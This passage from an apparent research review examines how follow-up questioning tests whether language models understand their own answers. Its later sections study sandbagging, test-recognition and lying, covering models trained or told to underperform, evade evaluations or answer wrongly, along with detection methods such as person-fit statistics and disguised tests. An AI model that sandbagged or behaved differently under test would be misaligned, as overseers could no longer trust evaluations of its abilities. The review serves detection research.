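| *The Generative AI Paradox*, passages | Yes | Existing benchmarks | Yes |
| *The Generative AI Paradox*, pictures | Yes | People who looked at the pictures | No |
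| Lehtinen and colleagues | Yes | Analyzing and running the code | Only for GPT-3.5 |
| *ReMind* | Yes | Running the code | Yes |
| *Explain-Query-Test* | No | The candidate | Yes |

When the first answer is visible and the answer key is independent, a failure is fairly convincing evidence that the candidate misread its own work. A pass is less informative, because a model that didn't write the answer might have passed too. When the first answer is hidden and the candidate wrote the key, both results are hard to interpret, because the candidate could fail due to an error in the key or pass by repeating a mistake it made there.

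None of the five designs combines a hidden first answer with an independent key. This would be fairly easy to do for explanations: the candidate could write the explanation, someone else could write the questions, and the key could come from a reference work. The examiner would then have to discard questions about anything the explanation got wrong, or mark them separately, so that false beliefs didn't count as understanding. It is harder for programs, because a candidate that can't see the program can't tell what a question about line 9 refers to.

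### The models of 2026

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on the leading models of late 2026. The closest results concern programs the models didn't write. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 short multiple-choice questions about what simple Python programs do. Six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered all 60 correctly. Yeltekin then removed the answer options from the 27 questions that still made sense without them, and the six models got 157 of 162 answers right (97%). The small open model Qwen2.5 7B got 83% with the options and 63% without.

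So the gap has probably closed on easy material. Models have tended to understand their own code better than code they didn't write, and a model that can follow any beginner's program should be able to follow one it wrote itself.

Models still fail on harder questions, though some of the failures probably come from flawed questions. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on questions about the values inside a running program. GPT-5 got 19% right when it had to answer at once and 65% when it could reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63 and 68%, although they differed widely in how well they predicted the programs' final results. Since models of such different ability reached almost the same score, some of the questions are probably ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, even though experts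 had checked them.

A pass rate near 100% among honest candidates prevents most false positives. If they pass 97% of questions, an examiner who flags anyone with three or fewer passes out of five would wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 of them. But if a model that has memorized its first answer passes 95% of questions about the visible text, a perfect score on five questions is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a model that understands its answer as from one that memorized it.

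The *ReMind* results allow a rough estimate of how well such questions distinguish understanding from memorization. A model that has memorized a program is in much the same position as one reading another model's program, so its pass rate on other models' programs can be used to estimate its pass rate on memorized ones. For DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval, passing on five out of five programs would favor understanding over memorization by about 11 to 1. For o1 at high effort, the ratio would be only 2.2 to 1, because o1 reads other models' programs much better. The true ratios may be lower, since a model is more familiar with a program it has memorized than with another model's program.

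Harder programs don't solve this. On LiveCodeBench, o1 failed far more often, but almost as often on its own programs as on the others, so the same five passes would favor understanding by only 1.7 to 1. An examiner who makes the code harder to follow will therefore fail more honest candidates without getting much better at catching memorizers.

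## What contradictions between a model's answers show

An examiner who doesn't know the right answer can still notice when a model gives two answers that can't both be true. If the model gives a film's release year as 2001 and later as 2003, at least one of those years is wrong. A test of this kind needs no answer key, so it is useful when the model can answer questions that the examiner can't.

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and sometimes the answers don't really contradict each other. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that names Hera as the Greek god of marriage. When an examiner model asks it who the Greek god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus, and it also says that Hera is the goddess of marriage. The examiner concludes that the original claim was false. But someone who knows Greek mythology could give either name, depending on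 whether they took "god" to include goddesses.

Agreement proves less than a contradiction does, because a model that has learned a false date can repeat it every time. How much an examiner learns from either result depends on two probabilities: *c*, that a model stays consistent with a right first answer, and *r*, that it stays consistent with a wrong one. A contradiction is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*) times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. If 70% of first answers are right, *c* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.6, a contradiction lowers the chance that the first answer was right from 70% to 23%, but agreement raises it only to 79%. If *r* is also 0.95, the chance stays at 70% after either result, because the model is as consistent with its wrong answers as with its right ones.

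### Why a few questions are enough for people

Sometimes a model's use of a concept contradicts its own explanation of that concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-4o in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

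The paper's formal framework is meant to explain why a teacher would be surprised to see this from a student. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each text in *X* as 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). There is one correct interpretation, *f*\*. The set *F*ₕ contains all interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones.

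A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of texts *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Nobody with a mistaken idea of the concept can get every question in the keystone right. Keystones can be short because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku.

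This could fail for a model. Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. A 5-8-5 poem about a tax office is then a keystone, because both groups would accept it and only people who know the 5-7-5 rule would reject it. But a model that accepts any short poem about nature would also reject the tax office poem, and so pass the test without applying the 5-7-5 rule.

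Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. A model has it if its interpretation matches *f*\* on a keystone but differs from *f*\* elsewhere. If *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that models might have, a keystone is a valid test of models when *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, though it would be enough for *F*ₗ to lie within *F*ₕ. The framework is awkward in one respect, because it treats an interpretation as a function, and a function gives the same text the same verdict every time. A model that accepts a poem on one occasion and rejects it on another therefore has no interpretation in this sense.

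### From definitions to applications

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task, using only the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept, produce an instance that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

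The published "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong. For yes-or-no tasks, the researchers double that share so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The table gives the shares without doubling. Its last two rows come from self-checking tests described below.

| Task | Published rate | Share wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classify given examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
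| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Classify examples the model produced itself | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade answers the model wrote itself | 0.62 | 31% |

One published criticism is that doubling the error rate makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to interpret. Some correction for guessing is reasonable, because a model that gets 27% of yes-or-no questions wrong is more than halfway from a perfect score to random guessing. But the paper describes the rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, which isn't true of the doubled figure, 0.55. Doubling also makes classification look like the models' weakest task, although they made the fewest errors on it.

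The critic overcorrected by halving the rates for all three tasks, when only the classification rates had been doubled. The game theory results confirm this. Each model had to produce one example for each of nine concepts, and GPT-4o's rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. A doubled rate would have been an even number of ninths.

The tasks make some of these errors hard to interpret. The game theory examples had to meet conditions such as having no repeated numbers, so a model could understand the concept and still fail by missing a condition. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on every concept they had defined correctly. For the psychological biases, the models had to decide whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and the answer key was the majority opinion of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these wrong, compared with 9% in game theory, where an example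 either fits the definition or doesn't. Some of the difference may come from posts that sensible readers would disagree about.

The same critic objected to the assumption about people, arguing that students often memorize definitions and standard problems and pass exams without much understanding. This undermines the experiment, which treats a correct definition as a keystone. It doesn't strictly refute the framework, because a set of questions that a student can pass by cramming isn't a keystone. The researchers support their use of definitions by writing that "we have faith" in people who can define a haiku clearly, but they didn't give the tasks to any people for comparison. The students' mistakes in the oral exams are a reason to make that comparison.

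Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, and they simulated a stricter test. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it classified ten further examples correctly. Models that did better than chance met this standard 19% of the time after a correct definition alone, and 40% of the time after a correct definition and four correct classifications. They call the improvement modest, but getting all ten right is a demanding standard. If errors are independent, 19% corresponds to getting about 85% of individual questions right, and 40% to about 91%.

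The experiment shows fairly convincingly that these models could recite definitions they couldn't reliably apply. It doesn't show that people differ from models in this respect. For an examiner worried about memorization, the result about models matters more than the comparison with people, because a model can memorize a definition.

### Showing a model its own examples

The application tasks were mostly written in advance, so they aren't own-output questions, but another of the paper's tests does use them. A model writes either an example of a concept, such as "time and mine" for a slant rhyme (a near rhyme), or something that is deliberately not an example. In a separate query, it is shown what it wrote and has to say whether that is an example of the concept. Each of nine models did this ten times for each of the 32 concepts.

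The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average, but the rates varied widely. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. In game theory, Claude's verdict conflicted with what it had set out to produce 52% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering, contradicted themselves in only about 2% of cases. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. If this pattern has held, the current leading models should rarely make such simple contradictions.

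The last test starts with a benchmark question that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. It also writes and grades a subtly wrong version of each answer, so a model that marks everything correct doesn't get a perfect score. In 31% of cases, the grade conflicted with what it should have been.

In the printed example, a Claude model correctly identifies second cousins and then writes a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Claude answers that they are third cousins, but when asked to grade that answer, Claude marks it wrong. The answer is right, because the two share great-great-grandparents, so the mistake is in the grading. An examiner who took the contradiction as evidence against the original answer would have rejected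 a correct one.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the published rate of 0.62 a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the model can approve its own mistakes. Those missed mistakes do make the rate too low, but it can also be too high. An arithmetic slip counts as a failure to understand the concept, and so does a planted "error" that leaves the answer correct.

The two self-checking tests point to different models as confused. Gemini 2.0 was among the most consistent models when classifying its own examples, with 4.5% contradictions, but the least consistent when grading its own answers, with 43%. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.5, but it should be positive if both tests measure the same weakness. One possible explanation is that some models grade leniently. A model that approved every answer would miss nearly all the planted errors and have a contradiction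 rate close to 50%, however well it understood the concepts.

### Cross-examining a claim

These tests compare two answers at a time. Cohen and colleagues instead had models ask many questions and look for a conflict among the replies, as a lawyer does with a witness. An examiner model receives a factual claim that the candidate has made and asks questions about it. It reads the replies and decides whether to ask more, for up to five rounds, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. An examination took six or seven questions on average.

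The method caught over 70% of false claims when three separate examinations voted on each claim, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. When GPT-3 examined its own claims only once, it caught between 65% and 70% of the false ones, and 71% to 82% of the claims it rejected were false.

The table shows how the voting version performed when ChatGPT examined its own claims on four sets of factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates.

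| Question set | Claims that were right | False claims caught | Right claims rejected | Accepted claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 81% | 76% | 3% | 94% |
| TriviaQA | 77% | 81% | 4% | 94% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 76% | 14% | 80% |
| PopQA | 46% | 84% | 15% | 82% |

Passing a cross-examination is much weaker evidence that a claim is true on hard questions than on easy ones. On PopQA, ChatGPT detected the largest share of false claims, but nearly one in five of the claims it accepted was false. Cross-examination still works far better than asking the model whether it is sure, which exposed only 18 to 36% of ChatGPT's false claims.

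The method works best when the model has the right answer stored. Cohen and colleagues also told the models to make up false claims, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica, and ChatGPT rejected 87 to 99% of the claims it had made up. An honest error is harder to catch because the model may not have the right answer stored to contradict it.

The researchers read 96 of the examinations to find out what went wrong. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the candidate had given at least one other false answer. In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many corners it has, the model again said eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron actually has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the model's answers were consistent with each other and correctly described a cube. If the model had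 kept describing a cube, more questions about corners and edges would not have produced a contradiction.

It's less clear that the examiner needs to adapt its questions to the replies. Cohen and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when they removed the follow-up rounds. For GPT-3 on Natural Questions, F1, a score that combines precision with the share of false claims caught, fell from 78.0 to 68.3. But the version that scored 78.0 used three votes, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. They don't say whether the version without follow-ups also used three votes. If it used only one, nearly all of the improvement came from repeating the examination rather than from the follow-ups. The results are similar on three of GPT-3's four question sets, but on the fourth, PopQA, a single examination with follow-ups scored about four points higher than the version without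 them.

### Turning an explanation into questions

A language model may also write poor questions. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve them by first breaking the candidate's explanation into small facts, each with a subject, a predicate and an object.

In one example, a guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and another is handing out flyers. The question is who is giving. The candidate explains that the first guest is donating items and is therefore giving, but then picks the second guest. The program extracts ⟨first guest, was, donating items⟩ from the question and ⟨donating items, is, giving items⟩ from the explanation. Because the object of the first fact is the subject of the second, the program can chain them and ask whether donating items implies that the first guest is giving. It counts any answer other than yes as a contradiction.

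The program first looks for a chain like this. If it finds none, it looks for an answer option that is the subject of a fact in both the question and the explanation, then for an option mentioned only in the explanation, and finally for one mentioned only in the question. A language model then turns the chosen facts into a yes-or-no question.

Eight people rated the results, with three ratings for each question. To get the top rating, a question had to be able to reveal a contradiction and come with the right expected answer. The best version of the program produced a top-rated question in 45.0% of attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best version that used a language model alone. The program produced no usable output in 30.0% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the language model.

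The study used only 20 explanations, all from one model, so the gap between 45.0% and 38.3% could easily be chance. The program made two attempts per explanation and produced 18 good questions, while the language model made three and produced 23. The program's main advantage is that it produced far fewer bad questions, 10 against 33, so an examiner who treats every unexpected reply as a contradiction would raise fewer false alarms with it.

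It would still raise some false alarms. From the charity dinner explanation, the program also produced the question "Is donating items giving?" with "no" as the expected answer, presumably because the candidate had picked the other guest. A candidate that sensibly answered yes to both questions would seem to contradict itself. Villa and colleagues rated the questions but didn't report how many contradictions they exposed, so it isn't known whether better questions catch more errors. They did find that longer explanations led to better questions, although the longest had only four sentences. This partly supports the earlier worry that a candidate's contradictions are harder to expose when it says little.

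### Judging an answer and producing one

Two studies from 2026 suggest that many contradictions arise because models are often better at recognizing a right answer than at producing it, rather than because they are confused about a concept. Their two answers can conflict even when they have some of the relevant knowledge.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. In one task, the model listed all the words that fit the rule. In the other, it saw the same words one at a time and said whether each one fit. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's chosen words that fit the rule with the share of fitting words that it chose. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when judging single words but 0.67 when writing the list.

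The researchers made a similar comparison for programs. A model either judged whether a program was correct or wrote a set of tests meant to accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. The table shows how much higher F1 was for judging programs than for writing tests, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and on.

| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
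| Listing words that fit a rule | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Listing words that fit a rule | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Writing tests for programs | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Writing tests for programs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

Reasoning nearly removed the gap for word lists, probably because it let the models check one word at a time before answering. It is very unlikely to have changed whether GPT-5.1 understood double letters. Testers should therefore let a model reason before both answers. Otherwise, a contradiction may only show that the model did too little reasoning before one of them.

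Reasoning helped less with the tests for programs. GPT-5.1's tests accepted only 39% of the correct programs without reasoning and 32% with it, a drop small enough to be chance. Opus's tests improved a great deal, from 49% to 79%, but Opus was still better at judging than at writing tests. A common fault in the open models that the researchers studied more closely was inventing requirements that the task never mentioned.

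Most of the errors in the word lists were omissions, which are a particular problem for an examiner who works from the candidate's own answer. She can ask about a word that was wrongly included, but not about a missing one unless she already knows that it belongs. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one.

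For facts, the gap between recognizing an answer and producing it depends on how often the fact appeared in training. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, including a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on reworded statements of these facts and tested them during training. The models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer name the cure, but they could recognize it for much longer.

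The researchers also replaced some of the answers with new ones partway through. The models then gave the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now false. So a model can contradict itself because the world has changed, or because two of its sources conflict.

The same stages appear in leading models. Nobody outside the companies can count how often a fact occurs in their training data, so Davidson and colleagues used public coverage as a substitute, treating stock-market closing prices as heavily covered, basketball scores as moderately covered and winning lottery numbers as barely covered. For obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor recognize the answer. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with more still they could do both. For basketball games from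 around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap, which makes sense because a model can't work out the score of an old basketball game the way it can work out which words have double letters.

There is nothing to understand about such a score, so these contradictions can only separate weak memories from strong ones, not memorized answers from understood ones. A model that has seen a leaked benchmark question only a few times may recognize the answer without being able to produce it, and would look inconsistent. One that has seen it hundreds of times would probably both produce and confirm the answer. An examiner who relied on this kind of consistency would therefore pass the most contaminated model. To detect the contamination, she would need to ask for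 something the memorized answer doesn't contain, as in the tasks models were given after a correct definition.

### Disagreement between models

An examiner can compare a candidate's answer with another model's instead of with the candidate's other answers. This could catch an error that the candidate repeats consistently, such as the claim that an octahedron has eight corners, as long as the other model answers correctly.

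However, the two models may share the error, since they learned from much of the same text. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on questions about stock-market prices, where each was right more than 90% of the time. Both were wrong on the same question over twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Shared errors make the method weaker but still useful. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors overlap at twice the rate expected by chance, the other model is still right on four out of five of the questions the candidate gets wrong.

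Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong, though the stronger model is more likely to be right. Gemini was stronger on these facts. When the two gave different answers to an open question and at least one was right, GPT-5.4 was the one that got it right only about 15% of the time. An examiner testing GPT-5.4 could therefore reasonably take a disagreement with Gemini as a sign of error, but in a test of Gemini it would usually mean that GPT-5.4 had made the mistake.

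If the questions were clear, a self-contradiction proves that the candidate got something wrong. It is therefore a better sign of error than disagreement with another model when the candidate is stronger than any model available for comparison. For a weaker candidate, disagreement with a better model is likely to reveal more, because it can expose errors that the candidate repeats every time. None of these studies tried both methods on the same claims, so they don't measure how much a second model would add to a cross-examination.

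## Can questioning expose deliberate underperformance?

An oral exam can expose a student who handed in a bought essay, because the examiner's questions can show that the student doesn't know the subject. A sandbagging model instead understates what it knows. It gives poor answers to questions it could answer well, and it can do the same with each further question.

The argument for using follow-ups to detect memorization depends on the candidate trying to pass. If the candidate may be sandbagging, a pass still shows ability, but a failure shows very little, because a candidate can get even the easiest question wrong on purpose.

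Suppose an examiner asks for the program that removes repeated names, and the candidate's version returns `seen` instead of `result`, so the names come back in lower case and in no fixed order. When the examiner asks why, the candidate replies that it thought `seen` kept the names as typed. Either a weak model or a strong model pretending to be weak could make this mistake and give this reply.

### What there is to contradict

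A model that deliberately underperforms on some questions may still show the hidden skill on others. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes models trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language. An examiner could expose them by asking the same question again in Spanish, or by setting other tasks that depend on the hidden skill. For example, a model that fails every question about probability but correctly prices an insurance policy has shown that it understands probability.

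Such contradictions can also have innocent explanations. The experiments with word lists showed that honest models are often better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one. A candidate that writes a faulty program and then spots the fault when asked about it may have been sandbagging, or it may not have checked its work.

If a model answers every question as a weaker model would, follow-up questions won't reveal any contradiction in its act. If each reply is equally likely to come from the pretending model or an honest weaker one, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many questions the examiner asks. This pretence would be hard to keep up, because the model has to judge which questions a weaker model would fail, and how. An examiner can therefore look for slips, or for evidence from before the pretence began.

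### Work the model has already done

Past output is most useful against sandbagging as a record of what the model can do. If a model wrote a working program for a customer last month, it was able to write that program, and it can't go back and make it worse. A test score that implies the model can't write such programs conflicts with that record, even before the examiner asks any follow-up questions.

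Suppose a model's programs passed the customers' own checks in 90 of 100 ordinary jobs, but the model solves only 60 of 100 programming tasks in a later test. The standard error of this gap is about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test may just be harder than the ordinary work. The examiner can check by giving both sets of tasks to other models that she has no reason to suspect. If they solve 85% of the ordinary jobs and 75% of the test, difficulty accounts for 10 points, and the unexplained gap is

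(90 − 60) − (85 − 75) = 20 points.

This gap would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove sandbagging. The customers may have given hints, let the model try several times or provided better tools than the test did. Some of the programs may also have been well-known ones that the model had memorized.

The examiner also needs to know that she is testing the model that did the earlier work. Companies can change a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that one online model's results differed on 33.6% of factual questions when it was asked them again two months later. Ordinary variation would have produced a difference of about 2%.

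A more basic limit is that ordinary use reveals little about some of the skills that matter most. Few customers ask for help with biological weapons, and developers train models to refuse those who do. An examiner would have to rely on evidence of related skills, such as planning routine laboratory work, and a model could be good at these without having the dangerous ability.

### Whether the pattern of answers fits one level of ability

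An examiner who has no such record can look for slips in the pattern of right and wrong answers. A strong student who pretends to be average may reach an average score by failing some easy questions and passing some hard ones, which an average student would rarely do.

*Person-fit* statistics measure how well a pattern suits any single level of ability. They use item response theory, the statistical model behind adaptive tests, which can also put scores from different tests on one scale. The model estimates the candidate's ability and then gives the probability that a candidate at that level would pass each question. Let ℓ be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of what the candidate actually did: the probability of passing for each question passed, and of failing for each question failed. The person-fit statistic is

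*l*_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / (standard deviation of ℓ).

A strongly negative value means that the pattern would be unusual for anyone with that ability.

For example, suppose six questions separate strong and weak candidates equally sharply, and a candidate who gets three right is expected to get them right with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A candidate who gets only the first three right has an *l*_z of about 1.0. One who gets only the third, fourth and fifth right has the same total but an *l*_z of about −4.2.

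Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 questions from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which refusing counts as the right answer. They told models that an evaluation was under way and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the instruction covered every request, only the category in which the model was usually weakest, or only requests that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers worded it plainly, as a persona or with an incentive. They set the cutoff at −0.87, which would wrongly flag 10% of the 171 ordinary models used for comparison.

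The table shows how many runs person-fit flagged.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain wording | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| On every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective caution is easy to detect because no single level of strictness explains it. The model refuses some requests that only the strictest models refuse, but complies with others that most models refuse. A model that is more cautious about everything is harder to detect because it looks like an ordinary strict model. With the plain and persona wordings, person-fit flagged 4 of the 21 uniformly cautious runs. Flagging each run at random with a 10% chance would catch at least 4 of 21 about 15% of the time, so person-fit may have detected nothing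 in these cases.

Comparing a model with its own past record worked much better against uniform caution. The researchers re-estimated each model's strictness from 40 questions and compared the result with an earlier estimate. This flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, including every plain and persona run that person-fit had missed. The typical shift was large enough that, for a question of discrimination 1, it would raise the chance of a refusal from 50% to 84%. Together, the two methods caught 94 to 97% of runs in each of the three groups, though their combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%, because person-fit alone contributes that much.

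These are good results, but for an easier problem than finding a hidden skill. The models were hiding their usual willingness to answer harmful requests, which raised their scores on a safety test. They were not asked to solve problems badly while appearing to try. Their past record also came from the same benchmark, under normal instructions. A model that always underperforms when it recognizes a test would have a low past score too, so the comparison would show no change. Using the model's answers from ordinary use could avoid this problem, but they are much harder to score on the same scale as a test.

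### Disguising the test

The examiner can also make a test question look like an ordinary user's question. If a model answers it correctly in a casual chat but not in an exam, the model evidently knows the answer.

In an informal trial of this idea, three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 200 biosecurity questions in two wordings. One read like a formal exam and the other like a message from a user careless about spelling. The models were told to answer wrongly if a question looked like part of a laboratory's test. Their accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal wording. Without the instruction, the wording made little difference, so the formal questions weren't simply harder.

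The questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues suspect that roughly a third of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, but this would affect both wordings, so it can't explain the gap. A more serious limitation is that the instruction told the models to decide whether to underperform based on a question's appearance, which is what the check varies. A model that had learned to sandbag in training might rely on something else, such as the question's subject, and give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

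The paired questions are new, but like records of ordinary use, they let the examiner compare the candidate with itself, without needing to know how well a model of its size should do.

### Scores that are too low

Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half the questions right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or fewer out of 50 only about once in 300 tests, so a patient who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them.

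In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) applied this reasoning to three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%, and a score had to be below about 6% to count as clear evidence of avoidance. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

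The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. They could avoid right answers, as the last column shows, but did so only when Cacioli told them exactly how.

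Llama underperformed by favoring certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding right answers. It chose option E or F for 58% of the questions, whatever those options said. On physics questions where the right answer was E, telling Llama to do badly raised its accuracy by almost 33 points. Cacioli suggests checking for shifts in which positions a model chooses, which would have exposed Llama immediately.

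A larger model would probably follow the instruction more competently, but the trial can't show whether it would score below chance. Even a competent sandbagger has no need to score that low. A below-chance score is strong evidence that a test-taker is avoiding correct answers, but the test misses anyone who underperforms less severely, which is why psychologists combine it with other evidence. An ordinary low score is therefore hardly any evidence of honesty.

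### Asking the model about its answer

A more direct approach is to question the model about the answer it has just given. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that reading transcripts couldn't dependably distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones. Follow-up questions might reveal more, and researchers have tried several kinds.

Early results suggested that direct questions don't work. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, told GPT-3.5 to give false answers to questions that it normally got right. When they questioned it about a false answer, it reaffirmed the answer more than 80% of the time without being told to. It never admitted lying when they asked, "Did you just lie?"

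Questions unrelated to the lie worked better. The researchers wrote 48 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, whether it sometimes feels good to lie, and whether the model would pick yes or no at random. They asked each one separately, from the same point in the conversation. A simple classifier then used the pattern of replies to estimate whether the model had lied.

On new questions to GPT-3.5, the classifier separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly. It was less accurate when the model had a reason to lie but hadn't been told to, for example when it played a salesperson with a poor product. In those scenarios, the classifier ranked a lie above an honest answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

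The classifier seems to respond more to a model's continuing tendency to lie than to a single false answer. Its estimates closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. When the researchers told a model that had just lied to be truthful from then on, the classifier could miss the lie. When they replaced an honest model's right answer with a wrong one, the classifier usually didn't flag it. So the classifier might detect a model that is sandbagging throughout a test, but its output is weak evidence of whether any particular wrong answer was deliberate.

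The method also transfers poorly to models that learned to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues tried a version with 50 unrelated questions on models that hide a trained behavior, including those that sandbag on mathematics. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared) was 0.85 when they told models to lie, but 0.50 on the trained models, the same as guessing.

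*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) asks a model roughly 50 standard questions about its own answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" The method feeds the probability of a "yes" to each question into a classifier, so even a model that always says yes can provide useful information. These probabilities predicted fairly well whether an answer was right. For GPT-4o-mini's answers to competition programming problems, the classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time.

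The researchers then used the same method to detect models they had told to answer questions wrongly or put bugs into programs. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a classifier that used the model's word probabilities without follow-up questions.

| Instruction | Model | Without follow-ups | With follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions wrongly | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% |
| Answer questions wrongly | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 93% |
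| Put bugs into programs | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 99% |
| Put bugs into programs | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 100% |

This is the most encouraging result for follow-ups, since writing bad code on purpose is similar to sandbagging. But the follow-ups added only two or three points for questions and four to 12 for programs. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of each model with and without harmful instructions. An examiner who suspects an unfamiliar model of sandbagging has no such examples, and if she had a copy she knew was honest, she could compare the test scores directly. The instruction also remained in the model's context during the follow-ups, so the replies may reflect the instruction more than the answer.

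### Honest models that confess

A model can also confess to sandbagging when it hasn't done any. Cooney and colleagues put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been trained to underperform, falsely confessed on three of them. It said that its training had taught it to underperform strategically on certain evaluations, to imitate a weaker model, and to sandbag on hacking puzzles when it had tools. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six. Three other ordinary models, Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI, made no false confessions.

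Five models trained to sandbag got the same questions, and all five said yes when asked whether they were trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. But both ordinary Llama models also said yes, and known sandbaggers of this kind have usually been built from Llama 3.3 70B. If a model's ordinary version also says yes, the model's own yes is no evidence that it was trained to sandbag.

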